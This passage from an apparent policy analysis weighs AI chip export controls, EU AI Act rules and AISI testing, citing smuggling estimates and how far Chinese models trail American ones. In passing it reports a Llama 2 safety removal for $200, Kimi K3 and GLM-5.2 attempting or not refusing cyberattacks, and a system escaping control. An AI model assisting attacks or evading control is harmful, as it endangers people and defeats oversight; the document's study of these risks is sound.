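| Gundlach | 1.6 times | 2.4 × 10^24 | 94 days |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 3 times | 3.7 × 10^23 | 14 days |
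| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 4.6 × 10^22 | 43 hours |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 1.0 × 10^22 | 9 hours |
| MIRI | 60 times | 4.6 × 10^19 | 3 minutes |

At sixfold progress, three years would bring the requirement below half of the 10^23 operations at which the Commission starts to treat a language model as general-purpose. At sixtyfold progress, a single H100 could do the training in about a day and a half. The sixtyfold result is hard to believe, and a rate measured over a short period may not last for three years. But even threefold progress would make a fixed threshold a poor guide to absolute danger within a few years.

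Small developers may benefit less from algorithmic progress than the table implies. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed newer components from small models to see how much each one had helped. They could explain less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency at small scales, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Most of the difference appeared to come from methods that help more as training runs grow, so a developer with a small cluster would not get the full benefit. But their largest models had only about 29 million weights, so they had to extrapolate a long way to modern training runs. They also left out most improvements in data, which Epoch AI thinks may explain much of the progress.

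Limiting chips might also slow the discovery of better methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes research finding that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. But once a laboratory publishes such a method, others can use it without repeating those experiments.

As algorithms improve, compute controls can keep helping a government stay ahead of China after they have stopped preventing others from training a model that can help make a pathogen. Sastry and colleagues point out that the developer with the most compute can use the better algorithms too, so it may keep its lead even as older abilities require less compute. That lead would not make a pathogen built with a weaker model any less deadly. A government worried about weapons could use the delay that controls create to build defences, such as better vaccines, but the delay would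 eventually end.

### Distillation and compute spent at use

A developer can also save compute through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, including one built by someone else. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier language model's abilities and took 3% of the compute. An export licence for chips does not stop a company from collecting an American model's outputs over the internet.

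Changing a finished model can take even less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) usually takes less than 1% of the original training compute. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200. Chip controls can't prevent this unless they stop the original model from being available.

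A model may also do better if it uses more compute while running, either to reason for longer or to produce many answers and select the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below a training-compute threshold could therefore match one above it. There are limits, since a model as capable as GPT-4 may not be able to make good use of 100,000 times its normal compute. A law could try to count the compute used while running too, but the total would depend on how each customer used the model, which its developer may not know in advance.

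Using more compute to run a model weakens training thresholds more than it weakens chip controls. Someone who needs thousands of times the usual compute to get a dangerous answer still needs chips, and Barnett suggests that only large clusters, which governments could already be monitoring, may be able to supply enough. Distillation weakens both policies because it reduces the compute needed for training and produces a model that needs little compute to run.

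### Facts that would favour each side

Theory alone can't settle these arguments, but each makes predictions that outsiders could check.

| Question | Limits on compute probably reduce the danger if | They probably fail, or add to it, if |
|---|---|---|
| What do American developers do with a lead? | They delay releases to fix problems, and delay longer when China is further behind. | They release at the same pace however far behind China is. |
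| How does China respond? | It trains fewer frontier models, or accepts inspections in return for chips. | It replaces imported chips with its own and refuses to discuss safety. |
| Where do dangerous abilities first appear? | They appear in the models trained with the most compute. | They appear in small or specialised models. |
| How soon can others copy them cheaply? | Copies take years and still need large clusters. | Copies take months and need only a few chips. |

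The share of its chips that China makes itself, and whether the best of them can train a frontier model, would be a better test of export controls than a slowdown in its AI industry. Both supporters and critics of the controls could expect a slowdown. Supporters would call it success, while critics could say it would last only until China's own factories caught up. For the danger from weapons, China's progress in chipmaking matters less than how soon a small group can reproduce what only the largest developers can do today.

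## What has been measured

Researchers have measured the effects of the chip controls much more than those of the EU rules or AISI. They can trace chips through customs records and court cases, and anyone can test a model whose weights are public. Researchers studying the EU rules mostly grade company documents, and hardly anyone has tried to measure AISI's effects.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. A chip's H100 equivalent is its peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by an H100's, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* The middle estimate is about a third of China's total AI computing power and three times what Chinese buyers got by importing the H20 legally.

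Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that chips equivalent to about 280,000 H100s were diverted. Epoch AI reduced that figure to allow for false allegations and shipments that never arrived, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who import chips themselves. The two methods gave middle estimates of 530,000 and 700,000.

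The weakest part of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is the allowance for undetected cases. Epoch AI guesses that journalists and officials have detected about 25% of smuggling, partly because that is roughly how much tax evasion gets caught, but the rate for chips could easily be different. If chips equivalent to 200,000 H100s reached China in the known cases, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of 250,000, and a rate of 10% would imply 2 million.

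Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, also account for about nine-tenths of the computing power that allegedly went to China. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia counted roughly 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and the Megaspeed figure is based on that gap. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the missing chips went to China.

Earlier estimates are similar, but they aren't independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) put the 2024 total at about 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk built on that estimate, and Epoch AI borrowed much of the method for its grey-market calculation. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

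Trade records are a better check because they don't depend on anyone catching a smuggler. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the price per chip in the Super Micro case, the difference would buy about 100,000 chips. A sixfold gap is large, although two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

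Smuggling on this scale shows that chips are getting past the controls, but the controls may still have an effect. Epoch AI says smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Few people would pay that much for chips they could easily buy legally, so the premium is fairly direct evidence that the controls make computing power more expensive in China.

Chinese buyers spent almost $18 billion on H20s, the legal alternative, or about $82,000 per H100-equivalent. The Super Micro servers cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, so even at double that price they provided more than twice as much rated speed per dollar. This comparison somewhat understates the H20's value, because rated speed doesn't account for its fast memory.

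### Shares of computing power

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI bases these shares on customs and production data, so they show where the chips are, not who uses them. China's 10% therefore excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia. Ownership data don't show who uses the chips either, because most frontier developers use chips they don't own, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Figures that count only verified systems are likely to miss some, so the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds.

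The American lead might have been large even without controls. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so they would probably have bought fewer chips anyway. But companies willing to spend $18 billion on a deliberately weakened chip would presumably have bought many better ones. Neither fact is enough to work out what China's share would have been.

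Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that its best chip is about half as fast as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory as the main bottleneck. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, so these estimates are some of the best evidence that a particular American rule matters.

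*China's AI Chip Deficit*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, reaches a similar result with assumptions that favour Huawei. It assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and 4 million in 2027. Huawei's computing power would still fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%. The article argues for keeping the controls, but its generous assumptions make the numbers hard to dismiss as advocacy.

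Those percentages measure competition better than they measure catastrophic risk. In the CFR scenario, Huawei increases its chip production fivefold but falls further behind Nvidia. China would still gain the ability to train models that it couldn't have trained before.

Some evidence also supports the critics' prediction that controls would push China towards its own chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed. But this happened when official Nvidia sales paused after the H20 restrictions, so it doesn't establish that Huawei produced more chips than it otherwise would have.

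### What Chinese developers report

Chinese developers have complained about chip shortages for years. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. A founder might exaggerate a shortage to win government support, but admitting that American policy is working is also awkward for a company trying to impress customers.

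More recent accounts come from anonymous sources. A person familiar with Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, told Reuters that the usual six months between its major releases could become 12 or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027, according to the Reuters report carried by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu, also called Z.ai, missed its planned November 2026 release date for GLM-5.5.

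Companies' responses to the November rule are stronger evidence than forecasts of delay. Moonshot reportedly cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to four South-East Asian countries. If the reports are right, the rule changed expensive decisions within days. Moonshot has also looked harder for computing power in Europe, so some of the lost capacity may move there.

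### How far Chinese models trail

A model's lag is the time between its release and that of an earlier American model with about the same ability. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, uses a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

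A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI computes the ability and difficulty values that best fit the models' actual results, then looks for the date when American models reached the same ability as the model being tested.

CAISI (2026) used 16 benchmarks and 35 models to estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 460 points higher on a scale where each 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

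DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months. The difference comes largely from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90%, close to GPT-5.5's 96%. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not, and the best models already answer nearly every question correctly on some of them. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, which makes it harder to pick tests that favor American models.

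The gap was smaller for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it comparable to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking. AISI also tested hacking, using 70 short tasks and several simulated networks, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts the lag at four to seven months. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months for a later model, GLM-5.3, and reports that the lag could grow to nine.

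| Chinese model | Evaluator | Type of test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five fields, including cyber | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short cyber tasks | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Several fields | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI and AISI | Cyber (short tasks at AISI) | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, cited by Ahmed | General ability | 6 to 7 |

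The range of four to seven months slightly understates DeepSeek's lag. On the simulated network attack, V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old and had not been among the leading models at hacking. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to improve the Chinese models' performance, so it may slightly overstate their lag.

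Evaluators disagree about whether the gap is growing. CAISI's chart of May 2026 showed it widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objects that an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant gap, and suggests that CAISI has a political agenda. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from the six to ten months seen during most of 2025. AISI compares open-weight models with closed ones, which is now close to, but not quite the same as, comparing China with the United States. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes a narrowing gap between open and closed models, now four to eight months.

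How far Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, trails the best American models depends on the measure. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, about three months after AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to do so. That one success may matter more than the average to an attacker who can keep trying.

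The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, against about 76% for the leading American models. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious kind of attack in the test, whereas the leading models did so on about half the tasks.

### Separating the controls from everything else

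A six-month lag could mean that the controls work well or that they make no difference, because nobody knows what the lag would have been without them.

A company that learns from the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, could stay about six months behind the leaders whether it has many chips or few, because its progress would depend partly on theirs. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to abilities taken from American models. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3 and credits changes to the model's design.

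A chip shortage may also do most of its damage to AI work other than a country's best model. A country with limited chips can concentrate them on a few important projects, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025).

RAND expects the chip shortage to limit how many Chinese companies reach the frontier, how many models they can train at once and how many customers they can serve. The lag of the best Chinese model does not measure any of these effects. RAND also expects the controls to matter more as training runs grow, since matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs.

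Months are also an awkward unit, because China could fall further behind in ability while its lag in months stayed the same. At the pace of progress that Ho and colleagues measured, a six-month lag equalled about 0.28 units of ability on their scale. If the pace of American progress doubled, the same lag would equal 0.55 units.

Comparing China with countries that can buy chips freely doesn't help much in estimating the effect of export controls. Epoch AI describes the United States and China as far ahead of everyone else, so many countries with better access to Nvidia's chips have weaker models. Money, engineers and data evidently matter a great deal too, and no other country has enough of all three to show how China would have done without the controls.

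The November 2026 rule offers a better comparison, because it should affect some Chinese companies more than others. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo says Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips, while other developers combine Nvidia and Chinese hardware. Researchers could compare how much each group's releases slow down. If the time between major releases rose from six months to 12 for the first group and from six to eight for the second, the four-month difference would be a rough estimate of the rule's effect.

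American companies tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time, which complicates the comparison. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that those defences mainly affect post-training, the later stage that refines a model, while limits on computing power mainly affect the large pretraining runs that come first. It would therefore be better to compare the size of pretraining runs than release dates. The comparison would still cover only a handful of companies, and they could affect one another, for instance if Moonshot bought Huawei chips that DeepSeek wanted.

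### Company documents under the EU rules

The Code of Practice asked leading companies for many things they already claimed to do. In *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (April 2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues compared the Code's third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies. For most of the safety measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. They looked for precedents and did not check whether the companies kept their promises.

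A later study suggests that the companies had promised little. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Because these criteria were not the Code's commitments, comparing the two studies wouldn't show what changed after August 2025.

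Public disclosure may even have got worse. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project that scores companies out of 100, reported an average of 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. The researchers had changed the questions and some of the companies, which could explain part of the fall. The index also covers only what companies publish. Under the Code, companies send their most detailed reports to the AI Office, so the office could be getting more information even if the public is getting less.

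No published study seems to have graded the same companies against the Code's commitments before and after the duties began. Such a study would also have to account for other causes of any change, since many companies had promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, and California's law now requires them. Comparing signatories with Meta, which refused to sign, would help a little, but the companies that signed may already have been more careful.

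There is similarly little evidence that the systemic-risk rules have delayed releases in Europe. In 2023, Google launched its Bard chatbot there about two months late, and in 2024 Meta said it would withhold models that can process images. Both cases mainly involved data protection and came before the systemic-risk duties applied. A delay would also be hard to interpret, because a company might be fixing a dangerous flaw or just waiting for legal review.

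### AISI and decisions about releases

No study seems to link AISI's tests to a changed release decision. The evidence that its findings led to fixes comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which chose what to disclose. A proper study would record what each company planned before the test, what AISI found and what the company then did. It could also compare models that AISI tested with models it didn't, but companies choose which models to share, and companies with the most to hide may be the least willing to share theirs.

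The Kimi K3 test is one of the few cases that outsiders can follow. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Kimi K3 was among the leading open-weight models by September, so the finding evidently did not prevent the release. The case is a fairly weak test of the institute's influence, though, because the testers also found that American models were much better at hacking.

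### The missing probability

No study seems to estimate how much any of the three policies has changed the chance of a catastrophe. Researchers can't calculate this from past events, because no such catastrophe has happened. The world would have an 86% chance of getting through three years safely if the annual chance of catastrophe were 5%, and a 97% chance if it were 1%. Three years without a catastrophe are therefore almost no help in telling which figure is right, let alone whether a policy changed it. Researchers could ask experts for estimates with and without each policy, but the results would only measure opinion. For now, anyone judging these policies has to use indirect measures.

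Lead time is a fairly good measure for misuse risk. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similarly capable models without safeguards. A longer gap helps only if defenders use it. Lead time is a poor measure for loss-of-control risk, because the first system to escape control might well belong to the leading developer.

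China's share of computing power is a less useful measure, because the same amount of computing power produces more capable models each year and running a finished model takes little of it. AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated network attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the advertised price, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. V4 Pro didn't get as far in the attack, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus.

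Testers need access to models to find many dangers before release, but the number of models tested is nearly useless by itself, because two hurried days with a minor model count the same as a month with the most capable one. A more informative measure would be the share of new frontier models that testers had access to for several weeks before release, with the safeguards off.

A company's disclosures are more useful when others can check them. DeepSeek's report of its own results may have been entirely accurate, but readers who relied on it would have put the lag at two months instead of eight. A regulator that relies on a company's safety report could be misled in the same way unless it can run its own tests.

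The number of flaws that companies fix comes closest to measuring a reduction in danger, since each fix closes a known route to harm. But nobody knows how many flaws remain, and better filters on ChatGPT or Claude don't stop an attacker from switching to a model with weaker protection. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building working cyberattacks, the model refused none of them.
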